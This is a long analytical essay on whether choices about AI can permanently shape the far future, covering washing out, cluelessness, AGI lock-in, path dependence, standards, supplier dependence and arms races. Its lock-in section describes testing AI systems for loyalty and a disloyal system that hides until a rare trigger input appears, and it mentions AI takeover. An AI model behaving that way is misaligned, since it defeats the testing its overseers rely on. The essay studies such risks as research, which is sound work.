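A year's delay in handing public services to an AI system can help people in the year 3000 only if its effects last until then. The effects of most decisions fade much sooner, because later governments repeal laws, companies fail, and other people often reach the same result a few years afterwards. Philosophers call this "washing out." A common objection to longtermism is that almost everything washes out, except perhaps human extinction.

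### The arithmetic of washing out

Suppose later events have a chance q of overriding an effect each year. The effect then lasts 1/q years on average, and the chance that it survives t years is (1 − q)^t. If q is 1%, the effect lasts 100 years on average and has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 years. If q is 0.01%, it lasts 10,000 years on average and has a 95% chance of surviving 500 years.

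An effect can end because someone reverses it or because the same thing would have happened by then anyway. Suppose a country bans AI judges. Each year there is a 1% chance that parliament repeals the ban, and a 4% chance that a later parliament would have passed the same ban if this one had not. The ban stays in force for 100 years on average, but the decision to pass it makes a difference for only about 20, because each year there is about a 5% chance that one of these two things ends the effect.

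Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), puts both possibilities into a single yearly rate, r, to test whether longtermism survives them. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other grant would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by a small amount p, after which the difference fades at the rate r. If civilisation stays on Earth and produces v years of healthy life annually, the second grant is worth roughly

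p × v/r

Tarsney deliberately sets p very low. If everyone on Earth worked only on improving humanity's chance of survival for a thousand years, that chance would surely rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^-14. With v at six billion, the survival grant is the better choice only if r is below about one in 83 million a year. If people start to settle other stars a thousand years from now, at a tenth of the speed of light, the future holds far more people, and the grant is still better with r as high as one in 7,400 a year.

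These limits depend heavily on the inputs. If p is one in ten billion and the solar system one day supports a hundred times as much wellbeing as today, the survival grant is worth more than the health grant at any r below 0.6% a year, even if people never settle the stars. Tarsney averages over possible values of r instead of choosing one, and low values dominate the average, as Weitzman found for discount rates. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars, and then a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million, the survival grant is worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant. Tarsney therefore judges the objection serious but not fatal, and worries that the case for longtermism may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous gains. Tarsney also expects the effects of reforming institutions and values to fade faster than those of extinction, because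 people can more easily undo reforms, or achieve them later if the first attempt fails.

William MacAskill doubts that extinction is such an exception. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), he puts the chance above 50% that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks aliens would be about as likely as not to settle this part of the universe one day. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here. He suggests that preventing it might be worth 75% less than people assume if the replacements were as good as us.

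AI takeover raises the same issue more sharply, since machines that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who calls that outcome a lasting disaster is already comparing the quality of two long futures. MacAskill sees no good reason to make that comparison but refuse to compare, say, a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. Both are comparisons of quality, as he says, but we can be far more confident about the first, and a decision-maker needs confidence about which future is better as well as a lasting effect.

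### Not knowing whether a distant effect is good

Some effects of our actions never fade, and nobody can say whether they are good. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. Even a few seconds' delay to passers-by changes which children are later born, just as a major policy does, and the differences multiply over the centuries. These effects don't reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be about 100 units from zero.

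Greaves thinks we can still ignore effects of this kind when deciding. Stopping for the old woman might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but walking on is just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out exactly in expected value. Cases with real arguments on both sides are harder. A charity that hands out bed nets against malaria saves children's lives, which changes the size of the population for generations. It may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. There are serious reasons to think the world has too many people and serious reasons to think it has too few, and no principle justifies treating them as evenly matched.

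Most decisions about AI are of this harder kind. A delay for testing, for instance, may also let a less careful country get ahead. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen considers a rule for such cases under which an option is acceptable unless another does better on every reasonable set of probabilities. When uncertainty is this deep, the rule permits many options. Mogensen concludes that no convincing decision theory combines a long-term outlook, an honest view of our uncertainty and the priorities that effective altruists usually recommend.

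According to Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Greaves suggests choosing projects aimed at the long term from the start, instead of hoping that short-term projects will have good side effects. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2023) expects few decisions to offer such a project, because effects may fade quickly, people may be unable to predict the ones that last, and they may not know of the actions that would do the most good. But Thorstad accepts that for a philanthropist who is free to fund any cause, a longtermist one would be far better than some alternatives. Sceptics therefore allow exceptions, and the most important one proposed is lock-in through advanced AI.

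### How advanced AI could make a goal permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in by the fall in uncertainty it brings. The uncertainty is based on the probabilities an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Extinction counts as lock-in under this definition.

Ord defined lock-in by whether anyone could still change the outcome. Finnveden and colleagues instead define it by what will predictably happen, because a system designed to avoid a change may still be able to make it. A regime may be locked in even though its dictator could abolish it tomorrow, because the dictator never will. They concede that this definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to argument.

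They mainly argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every relevant task, including physical work, at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say little about whether anyone would want such an institution. Suppose a world government wants to enforce a constitution forever.

The government must first record what the constitution means. A written text leaves too much open, since nobody can ask dead authors about technologies they never imagined. An AI system could discuss thousands of borderline cases with the authors while they are alive, and the government could then store the trained system as a permanent judge. This assumes that a system can learn a complicated goal in enough detail to apply it to new cases. If the authors disagreed without noticing, the government would preserve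 their confusion.

The stored judge must also survive damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corrupting a given piece of data between inspections. If the government keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 inspections, and with nine copies about once in 80 million. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all. But these figures assume that the copies fail independently, and they would not hold if all the copies shared a software flaw or an attacker could reach them all.

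Next, the AI systems that carry out the constitution must actually pursue its goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not yet know how to guarantee this, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and small errors in their goals would be tolerable. The government could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could ban faster but less reliable competing systems. If even this easier problem proved too hard, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with other goals would end up in charge, so ordinary politics would not resume.

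Even a loyal system might change as it learns, because error correction protects its stored data but does not stop it from drawing new conclusions from that data. The government could therefore restart the original judge whenever a difficult case came up, and compare its ruling with those of the systems in daily use. It could start several copies, brief each one differently and let them argue. It could also reset working systems often and test them in thousands of simulated emergencies. If some argument reliably changed the judges' minds, the government could keep all its systems away from that argument or, at the extreme, halt all work in philosophy and technology.

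This part of the argument has the most obvious gaps. The original judge has to learn about a very different world before ruling on it, and the learning may change the judge. Testing could also miss a disloyal system that waits to misbehave until it sees an input that is easy to recognise but practically impossible for testers to produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely when such an input appears, or reading its internal workings. The second approach assumes that humans or other AI systems will learn to understand those workings well. Every institution that keeps thinking about ethics may also end up with the same values, in which case only institutions that refused to think about it could lock in different ones.

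Finally, the government must put down rebellions. With loyal AI systems as its soldiers, officials and workers, it would no longer depend on people who could strike or mutiny. It could also assign an AI watcher to every citizen. At the 2022 prices Finnveden and colleagues use, computing power equal to a human brain cost around $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year per person watched. The cost of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past, so constant surveillance of everyone might become cheap.

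All this assumes that the government already dominates the whole world militarily and economically. Otherwise a rival power could defeat it, and a group that escaped into space could become a rival later. The paper treats computer security as the main uncertainty here, since a single successful attack might do far more damage in a world with one centre of power. It treats natural disasters as a smaller concern. Ord's estimate of natural existential risk, one in 10,000 per century, already implies an average of a million years between such events, and machines with stored energy could survive a darkened sky that would starve people.

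Finnveden and colleagues consider the steps on storage and defence solid, and those on loyalty less certain. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because a government that accepted complete stagnation could avoid most sources of change. Leaving aside an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. The argument is persuasive as a conditional, since it is hard to see what would end the regime if the AI systems were loyal and the government dominant. Both conditions are very demanding, and neither holds today.

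### MacAskill's three tests

According to MacAskill, an effect on the far future must pass three tests. It must be something history could easily have gone without, it must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and it must change how good we should expect the future to be. Britain's railway gauge passes only the first. Tarsney mentions that a corrosion-resistant object deep underground could easily stay there for a million years without mattering to anyone. A world government's choice of constitution could pass all three tests.

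MacAskill describes several other ways an effect could last. If medicine stops ageing, or if rulers can copy their minds into computers, the same people could hold power indefinitely. He imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People will also be able to design the minds that come after them. A regime would not need secret police if all its subjects were designed to love it sincerely. Even in a free country, moral progress may end if it depends on young people seeing things afresh and parents choose their children's convictions.

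People may even make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot could choose never to doubt a religion, and never to want to doubt it, so that no later evidence would have any effect. Effects could also last because the usual causes of upheaval disappear. Once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent, new technology can no longer upset the balance of power. If defence becomes much easier than attack, whoever holds territory keeps it. This could matter most in space, where the first groups to reach other stars might own them for good. MacAskill estimates that sending small craft to every star in the galaxy would take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

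A reader of MacAskill's summary for Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight and evolve, as living things do, and so keep the future open. The summary contains two possible answers. Strong defences could make fighting pointless, or two countries could bind themselves by building armies of AI systems that obey a treaty between them. The second answer requires each side to verify how the other's AI systems will behave, which nobody can yet do. If attack remains easier than defence and verification fails, the future could stay open in the way the reader suggested.

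MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds today. If the variance fell by a third by 2100, the odds would then be roughly 79 to 21 in favor of either outcome.

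He offers the figure as a personal judgement and does not derive it. It relies on advanced AI arriving early, for which he cites a 2025 forecast on the site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2045. Variance can also fall without anyone controlling the result, as it does when a coin is tossed and lands. For a government, the useful part of the estimate is the part that depends on decisions it can make and whose direction of effect it can predict, and that part must be smaller than a third.

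### Whether short-lived power can become permanent

A regime can last without being designed to be perfectly stable at the outset. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to hold power for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for 40 after that. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a ruling group could spread the cost over time, develop the technology as it went, and gradually decide which values to lock in.

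Whether this works depends on how the chance of failure changes from one step to the next. The table shows the chance of getting through every step if the first has a 5% chance of failure.

| Chance of failure at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 5% divided by the number of the step | 86% | 77% | 69% |
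| Half that of the step before | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the chance of failure stays at 5%, the regime is certain to fail eventually. It is also certain to fail in the second row, where the chance falls but not fast enough, though this is likely to take an extremely long time. The regime has a real prospect of lasting for ever only if the chances shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite, as in the last row.

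But a regime can matter enormously without lasting forever. In MacAskill's example, the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, so ten periods take about 10,000 years and 20 take about ten million. If the chance of failure is 5% in every period, the regime has a 36% chance of lasting ten million years. Keeping the chance that low is hard, because the yearly risk has to halve with each new period. A regime with a steady risk of 0.5% a year would also have about a 5% chance of failing in its first ten years, but its chance of failing would rise to 10% over the next 20 years, 18% over the next 40 and 33% over the next 80. It would have practically no chance of reaching year 10,000.

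MacAskill gives strong evidence that rulers would try to make their control last. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people and led to the end of their religion in Europe. In England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. These cases show how much rulers want lasting control, but they don't show rulers repeatedly halving the danger to themselves, and Mary's restoration of Catholicism hardly outlived her. The claim that rulers could keep reducing that danger depends on advanced AI giving them something that no earlier ruler had.

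### What the historical record can show

National constitutions are useful for estimating how long institutions ordinarily survive, because their drafters usually hope they will last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that half of the constitutions written since 1789 fail within about 19 years. If the risk were the same every year, a constitution would have a 3.6% chance of failing each year, and only about one in a thousand would last 190 years. The American constitution has lasted since 1789, so some constitutions face a much lower risk than others. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are detailed, easy to amend and made with wide participation.

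How long a document lasts is an imperfect measure of how long its effects last. A new constitution often copies large parts of the old one, and judges can change the meaning of a text that stays in force. MacAskill suggests that the American founders' influence may yet last extremely long, if the United States leads in AI and builds its liberal principles into the institutions that follow. For that to happen, the principles had to survive by ordinary means until the technology arrived.

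Some economists have found effects of much older events. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compared districts on either side of the boundary of a forced-labour system that Spain ran in the Andes from 1573 to 1812. Households inside the old boundary now consume about 25% less than those just outside it. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) found that German towns that had massacred Jews during the Black Death were more likely to attack them again in the 1920s. If these results are sound, some effects last for centuries without anyone enforcing them.

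Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) showed how easily this kind of study can go wrong. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, wealth and much else, so a hundred districts may provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence, and two maps with no connection can appear strongly related. Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with random numbers that were similar for nearby places. In most of the studies, the random numbers commonly explained the modern outcome better than the historical event did.

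Kelly's result removes much of the apparent evidence that history leaves traces, though it doesn't prove that there are none. Even a sound study starts from a trace that someone has already found, so it can't show how many similar events left nothing behind, or whether anyone at the time could have predicted which events would have lasting effects. The historical record therefore gives a government little reason to expect its reform to matter in 500 years under ordinary conditions.

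Advanced AI may change the conditions that have kept history from settling. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins and then comes to rest. The comparison correctly shows that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval. We know why a wheel stops, but to judge whether history will settle, we need to ask what has kept it changing.

Finnveden and colleagues list four causes of change in regimes and values. Foreign powers overthrow regimes, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders and generations die, and people rebel. New technologies also favour new values, as when printing helped Protestantism to spread. The evidence on how much each cause contributes is thin and partly conflicting. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the replacement of dead leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet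 Union and communist China. Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if nobody aged, because something else would usually remove them.

Sandberg's finding reflects a general difficulty in making regimes last, because removing some causes of collapse leaves the others in place. Suppose that each of the four causes has a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year, so that regimes last 25 years on average. Removing one cause raises the average to 33 years, and removing three raises it to 100. The regime lasts for millions of years only if AI suppresses all four almost completely, along with any cause that nobody has thought of. We cannot infer from past regimes whether AI would succeed or fail at this, because none had officials who never died and soldiers who never changed sides. The case for extreme stability therefore rests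 on the engineering argument, and decision-makers should weigh that argument by how plausible its assumptions are. Ordinary failure rates remain the best guide to how long laws and treaties will last if people still have to enforce them.

### One hand-over, two sets of terms

The cabinet that may hand its tax and welfare offices to AI systems can now estimate how long its decision would matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that if it hands the work over, there is a 2% chance each year that a later government takes it back. If it refuses, there is an 8% chance each year that a later government hands the work over anyway, because other countries are saving money that way. The decision then makes a difference for about ten years. Making the hand-over almost impossible to reverse, which cuts the 2% to 0.1%, extends this only to about 12 years, because later governments would have handed the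 work over even if this cabinet had refused.

The terms of the hand-over may last much longer. In one version, parliament can change the system's instructions by an ordinary vote. In the other, the system checks every proposed change against its original instructions and can refuse it. Suppose the second version, once in place, has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, and a country that began with the first has a 0.5% chance each year of moving to the second. The choice between them then matters for about 167 years on average, long enough for far more capable systems to arrive and make the refusals harder to overcome. On these figures, the ministers should worry more about who can amend the instructions afterwards than about whether to automate the offices.

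## How early choices can fix the course of AI development

A government that wanted its AI system to refuse later amendments would have to build it that way. Technologies can also settle on one course without anyone intending it, because each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is the most common explanation for path dependence. The best-known cases, such as keyboards and railway tracks, have lasted for generations, but people could have changed them with enough money and effort. Writers on AI often blur the difference between courses that are hard to reverse and courses that can't be reversed. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), for example, warns that established trajectories become "difficult or impossible to reverse". The difference matters because an irreversible choice could affect everyone who lives after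 it, while a difficult reversal raises the question of who will pay for it.

### How chance can decide between technologies

When cars first arrive on an island with no traffic laws, some drivers keep left and others keep right. Once a large enough majority uses one side, everybody else joins them, and nobody could have predicted which side it would be. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) turned this example into a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

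Suppose people choose one after another between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person rates their favourite at 10 and its rival at 8, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its rating. (Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapts these numbers from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.) If a people have chosen A so far and b have chosen B, someone who prefers A will still choose B when

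8 + 0.1b > 10 + 0.1a, or b − a > 20

From then on everyone chooses B, including the people who would have liked A better, and its lead can only grow.

Until that happens, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The contest ends when either technology leads by 21, which takes 21², or 441, adopters on average. If A leads by k, its chance of winning is (21 + k)/42. So if the first seven people all happen to prefer A, its chance rises from 50% to 67%, although neither the technologies' basic merits nor the public's tastes have changed.

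Chance matters less if one technology is more popular from the start. The table shows how this depends on the strength of increasing returns.

| Added by each earlier adopter | Lead that ends the contest | Average adopters needed if tastes are evenly split | Chance that A wins if 51% prefer it | Chance that A wins if 55% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 53% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 441 | 70% | 99% |
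| 0.01 | 201 | about 40,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Early accidents therefore decide the outcome only when returns are strong or tastes are almost evenly split. There may also be no winner. If the bonus from earlier adopters stopped growing at 1.5, it could never outweigh a preference worth 2, and both technologies would survive. Arthur accepts that this can happen once users have learned everything there is to learn about a technology.

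The model also shows that the subsidy needed to reverse the result rises with every adopter but remains finite. When A has 80 adopters and B has 59, someone who prefers B gains only 0.1 by choosing A, so a subsidy of 0.2 for B would win them back. When A has 200 adopters, that gain is 12.1. By then small subsidies have no effect, and one large enough to work would drive A out instead of restoring a balance.

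### Whether markets get stuck with the worse option

David's (1985) *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of path dependence. The designers of an early typewriter arranged its keys partly to stop the mechanism jamming. That mechanism soon went out of use, but typing schools had first taught eight-finger typing on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the keyboard that offices had. Few people adopted the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, although some experiments suggested it was much faster, and Arthur's 1983 paper repeated a figure of 35%.

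Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They showed that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6%. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman put it at about 10%. Puffert accepts that the cost of switching would outweigh gains of this size, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing lessons helped QWERTY to win. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that the layout was an efficient design for its time and not an accident. Even if they are right, people have kept it for well over a century after the original machine disappeared. The keyboard is therefore good evidence that early choices persist, but not that they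 do much harm.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the theory. In another version of Arthur's model, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and 0.1 more to each one after that, while technology B starts at only 4 but gains 0.3 each time. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards, although the first 100 people would have gained 390 points more in total from B. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that a company that owned B could profit by preventing this. On these figures, discounts worth 63 points in total would attract the first 20 adopters. B would then be worth as much as A without a discount, and the owner could recover the money by raising the price. They concluded that a market will rarely keep a worse technology if replacing it would be worth the cost.

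This reply works only if somebody owns the better technology and knows in advance how good it will become. Ownership was divided in Britain, where the railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons that belonged mostly to the collieries. According to research by Scott that Puffert describes, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%, with a return to society of about 24%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law required it to carry them or compensate their owners. The old wagons stayed in use for decades, until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War, and were then quickly replaced.

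Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, described a case in which governments made the early choice. Engineers had developed the light-water reactor for American submarines. During the Cold War, the United States wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear power quickly, so it adapted this design for power stations instead of looking for the best one. Experience with light water then made it the sensible choice for each new station. Gas-cooled reactors had at first looked likely to dominate (*Pressuring light water*, Nuclear Engineering International), but light water still leads among reactors under construction. Cowan thought other designs might have been better with equal development, but this is hard to prove because they never received it.

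Experiments avoid this difficulty, since the experimenters decide which option is worse. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, had people choose repeatedly between competing platforms, and sometimes gave the inferior one a head start. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), the players "never got stuck on the inferior platform" in sixty runs. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that when platforms differed mainly in quality, players always ended up on the more efficient one, even when both could in theory have survived.

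However, the result is fragile. In *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced it, then raised some of the payoffs for combinations of choices on which the players would not settle. This didn't change which platform was better, which was riskier, or how much a player could be sure of getting, but the players moved to the better platform less reliably. People can evidently escape a bad standard when they can see that another is better, but small details can stop them. Nobody can draw up a reliable table of payoffs for rival ways of building AI, so the experiments are only limited evidence that people could abandon a bad one.

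### Why governments find it harder to change course

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) argues that politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are. Parties and lobbies are expensive to start, and people prefer to join those they expect to succeed. Laws bind even people who dislike them, whereas an unhappy customer can go elsewhere. Those who hold power can rewrite the rules to keep it. It is also hard to tell whether a policy is working, because politics has no measure as clear as prices or profits.

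Mistakes are also harder to correct in government than in business, because a failing ministry usually has no rivals to which it can lose customers. Short terms of office discourage changes whose benefits come late. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to deal with the long-term finances of the US pension system because he saw them as "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Politicians also make laws hard to repeal to bind opponents who may soon hold office.

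Pierson's figures on persistence are suggestive but less striking than they look. They come from Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. But the study covered only groups that had become unusually large, and three-quarters of these had since fallen below 1%. Pierson also allows that a government can end an established arrangement by ordering everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it moved towards the metric system. He expects this to work mainly when people need to coordinate and switching takes little money or effort.

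In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore advised decision-makers to favour technologies whose faults they could correct later.

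Leaded petrol illustrates the second half of the dilemma better than the first. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and some doctors warned about the lead that decade, so ignorance was only part of the problem. The delay of nearly a century did enormous harm, but every country eventually stopped selling it for cars, the last being Algeria in 2021.

### Chips and data centres built for one method

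Nearly all frontier AI uses large neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting billions of numbers. Companies have designed chips, software and data centers around the calculations these networks need. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware rather than because they are better. Researchers had the main method for training neural networks in the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after people found that chips made for video games ran them well. A rival method that ran badly on today's chips would look worse than it was, and so attract less money to develop chips suited to it.

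*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) names path dependence as one way in which AI could increase environmental damage. It cites a McKinsey estimate that data centres' demand for power will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for about 70% of capacity. Investment on this scale puts a lot of money at stake if methods change, but it does not show that companies would be unable to change them. The buildings, cooling systems and power lines would serve almost any method that needs a great deal of computing, so they commit their owners to large-scale computing more than to one kind of AI.

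Companies replace AI chips after several years, while buildings and grid connections last for decades. An early choice lasts at least as long as the equipment and can last longer. None of the early railways' track or rolling stock is still in use, but Britain has kept their gauge because new track and trains had to fit those already in use. Software and chips depend on each other in a similar way. But the owner of a better method could profit from it, much as Liebowitz and Margolis described, and several large companies already design their own AI chips. It seems plausible that an early choice could persist for ten or twenty years, but not permanently.

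Using neural networks for even ten more years could have much longer-lasting effects if advanced AI arrived in that time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that another method replaces neural networks, and a 5% chance each year that governments give AI systems powers they can never take back. The chance that governments give those powers to neural networks before another method replaces them is then 5/(10 + 5), or about one in three. If neural networks were harder to understand or control than the alternative would have been, the effects of having used them first would be permanent.

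### Technical standards

A standard for AI might specify how systems exchange data, identify themselves or record what they have done. Replacing a standard is hard because each user wants to switch only if the others do. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. Standards for AI can therefore spread quickly, but none has existed long enough for anyone to know how hard it would be to replace.

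The record for railways is longer and mixed. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, but its railways adopted a single standard soon after demand for long-distance traffic grew. Australia still has three gauges. Spain's different gauge has become a greater burden as its trade with the rest of Europe has grown, but Puffert gives an estimate of $5 billion for converting it. Countries faced the highest costs when they let separate networks grow large before seeing the need to join them.

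AI may make some early choices easier to reverse. Agents that can do a day's skilled programming can also rewrite old software for a new standard or build a converter between two standards, so a standard for data formats probably matters for only a few years. Agents can do less to add a missing feature that works only if everyone adopts it. The 1982 email standard had no reliable way to prove who had sent a message. Engineers have since added checks, but forged email is still common more than forty years later. If a standard for AI agents doesn't require proof of who is responsible for each agent, that gap could also last for decades.

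### Dependence on a few suppliers

A handful of corporations control most of the leading AI research, as Jedlička notes, and most countries buy AI from abroad. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches, press releases and other statements by ten African governments and the African Union, together with national strategies. Every government presented AI as a means of development. When they discussed risks, they focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs, and said little about dependence on foreign technology. Iluobe and Selvan point out that public statements do not measure what governments do. Their evidence shows that few governments are publicly planning for dependence, but it does not show how hard that dependence would be to end.

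Dependence becomes expensive when a customer can no longer do without the supplier. Staff leave, records end up in the supplier's formats, and other offices adapt to the way its system works. The cabinet that may hand over its tax and welfare offices could estimate this cost in advance. Suppose two companies would each do the work for $500 million a year on a ten-year contract. Switching from the first to the second would cost $2 billion at the start, plus $400 million for each year the offices have spent adapting to the first company's system. Ignoring discounting, the first company could charge up to $700 million a year at the start, and $900 million after five years, before the government would save money by switching.

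If the government paid an extra $30 million a year to keep the second company running a few offices, it might keep the cost of switching suppliers at $1 billion and the highest price at $600 million. This could avoid an overcharge of up to $300 million. Models with openly released weights would also reduce a supplier's power over a government, which could run its own copies.

On these figures, the government can always leave, so its dependence is costly but not permanent. A business that uses AI to draft letters could probably change supplier within months. A ministry that has dismissed everyone who understood its work might need a decade or more to train replacements. The danger is greater if the supplier can stop a government from leaving, for instance because its systems also run the police, the courts or the army. The supplier would then have power over the government, and money might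 not be enough to end it.

### National race strategies

A country that believes its rival is racing to build advanced AI has a reason to race too, and its response confirms the rival's fears. Arthur noted that even poorly founded expectations about which technology will prevail can be self-fulfilling. Jedlička makes a similar point with bank runs, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Two countries that would both rather go slowly may still race if neither trusts the other to do the same.

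Racing also creates groups that want the race to continue. After the Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb, the United States kept spending heavily on military science, and a lasting alliance of defence firms, researchers and officials formed around this spending. Jedlička sees a similar alliance forming around AI. The current US administration regards it as critical to keeping the country's lead, while China is putting vast state resources into AI research. Pierson's reasons why correction is slow apply fully to such an alliance, because its members have money and influence to protect.

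There is good evidence that races persist, but also that countries can reverse them. The world's stock of nuclear warheads reached about 70,000 in 1986, four decades after the first bomb, and has since fallen by more than four-fifths. The United States and the Soviet Union began the deepest cuts when their political relations improved, although both still had large weapons industries. The history of the reactors Cowan studied suggests that the effects of a race can outlast the rivalry behind it. The type of reactor chosen during the Cold War is still the standard, although the Cold War ended in 1991.

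A race strategy for AI could therefore plausibly last for decades and remain reversible throughout, but its results may be irreversible. If one country used advanced AI to gain permanent control over the others, or if the competing countries lost control of their systems, abandoning the strategy afterwards would not undo the outcome. Nuclear rivals had forty years to reverse course partly because they did not use their weapons on each other. Countries racing towards advanced AI may have much less time, since they would use their systems as soon as they had them.

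### Models that learn from their users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI models trained on people's writing could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones, as people increasingly learn from those models. A model picks up common views from its training data and repeats them to millions of users. Some users adopt those views and write them down, and developers train the next model on that writing. Minority opinions can become rarer with each round without anyone intending it.

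Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with language models and also examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In those records, the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions of the models came out, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but the drop could have other explanations, such as new versions attracting different users or encouraging people to use them for different tasks. A fall in the variety of conversations also doesn't show that people's beliefs became more alike, let alone that they couldn't diverge again.

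If AI models underrepresent a minority view, how long the effect lasts would depend on whether some people keep forming their opinions independently. Suppose 30% of people hold the view, and each new model expresses it only nine-tenths as often as it appears in the training data. If everyone copied the models, the share would fall to about 10% after ten models and below 4% after twenty. But if a fifth of the data always came from people who form their opinions independently, and 30% of them held the view, its share of the data would settle at about 21%.

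The loop alone would probably narrow opinion for only years or decades, because people can recover lost opinions from old books as long as they still read them and think for themselves. The narrowing could last much longer if people came to rely on models to judge which ideas deserve attention, or if those in power used advanced AI to make one set of values permanent. Developers can help keep the effect temporary by maintaining a supply of writing that no model has influenced. This is easier now than it will be later, because they already have large collections of text from before chatbots were widely used, but will find it increasingly hard to tell which new writing is free of that influence.

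## When to wait before an irreversible step

Keeping a stock of writing from before chatbots takes few resources and lets developers decide later how to use it. Keeping other choices open requires larger sacrifices, so someone has to judge whether the delay is worth them. Economists studying dams and roads in the 1970s found that if a step can't be undone, and people will know more about its effects later, a positive expected value is not enough to justify taking it now.

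### The value of an open choice

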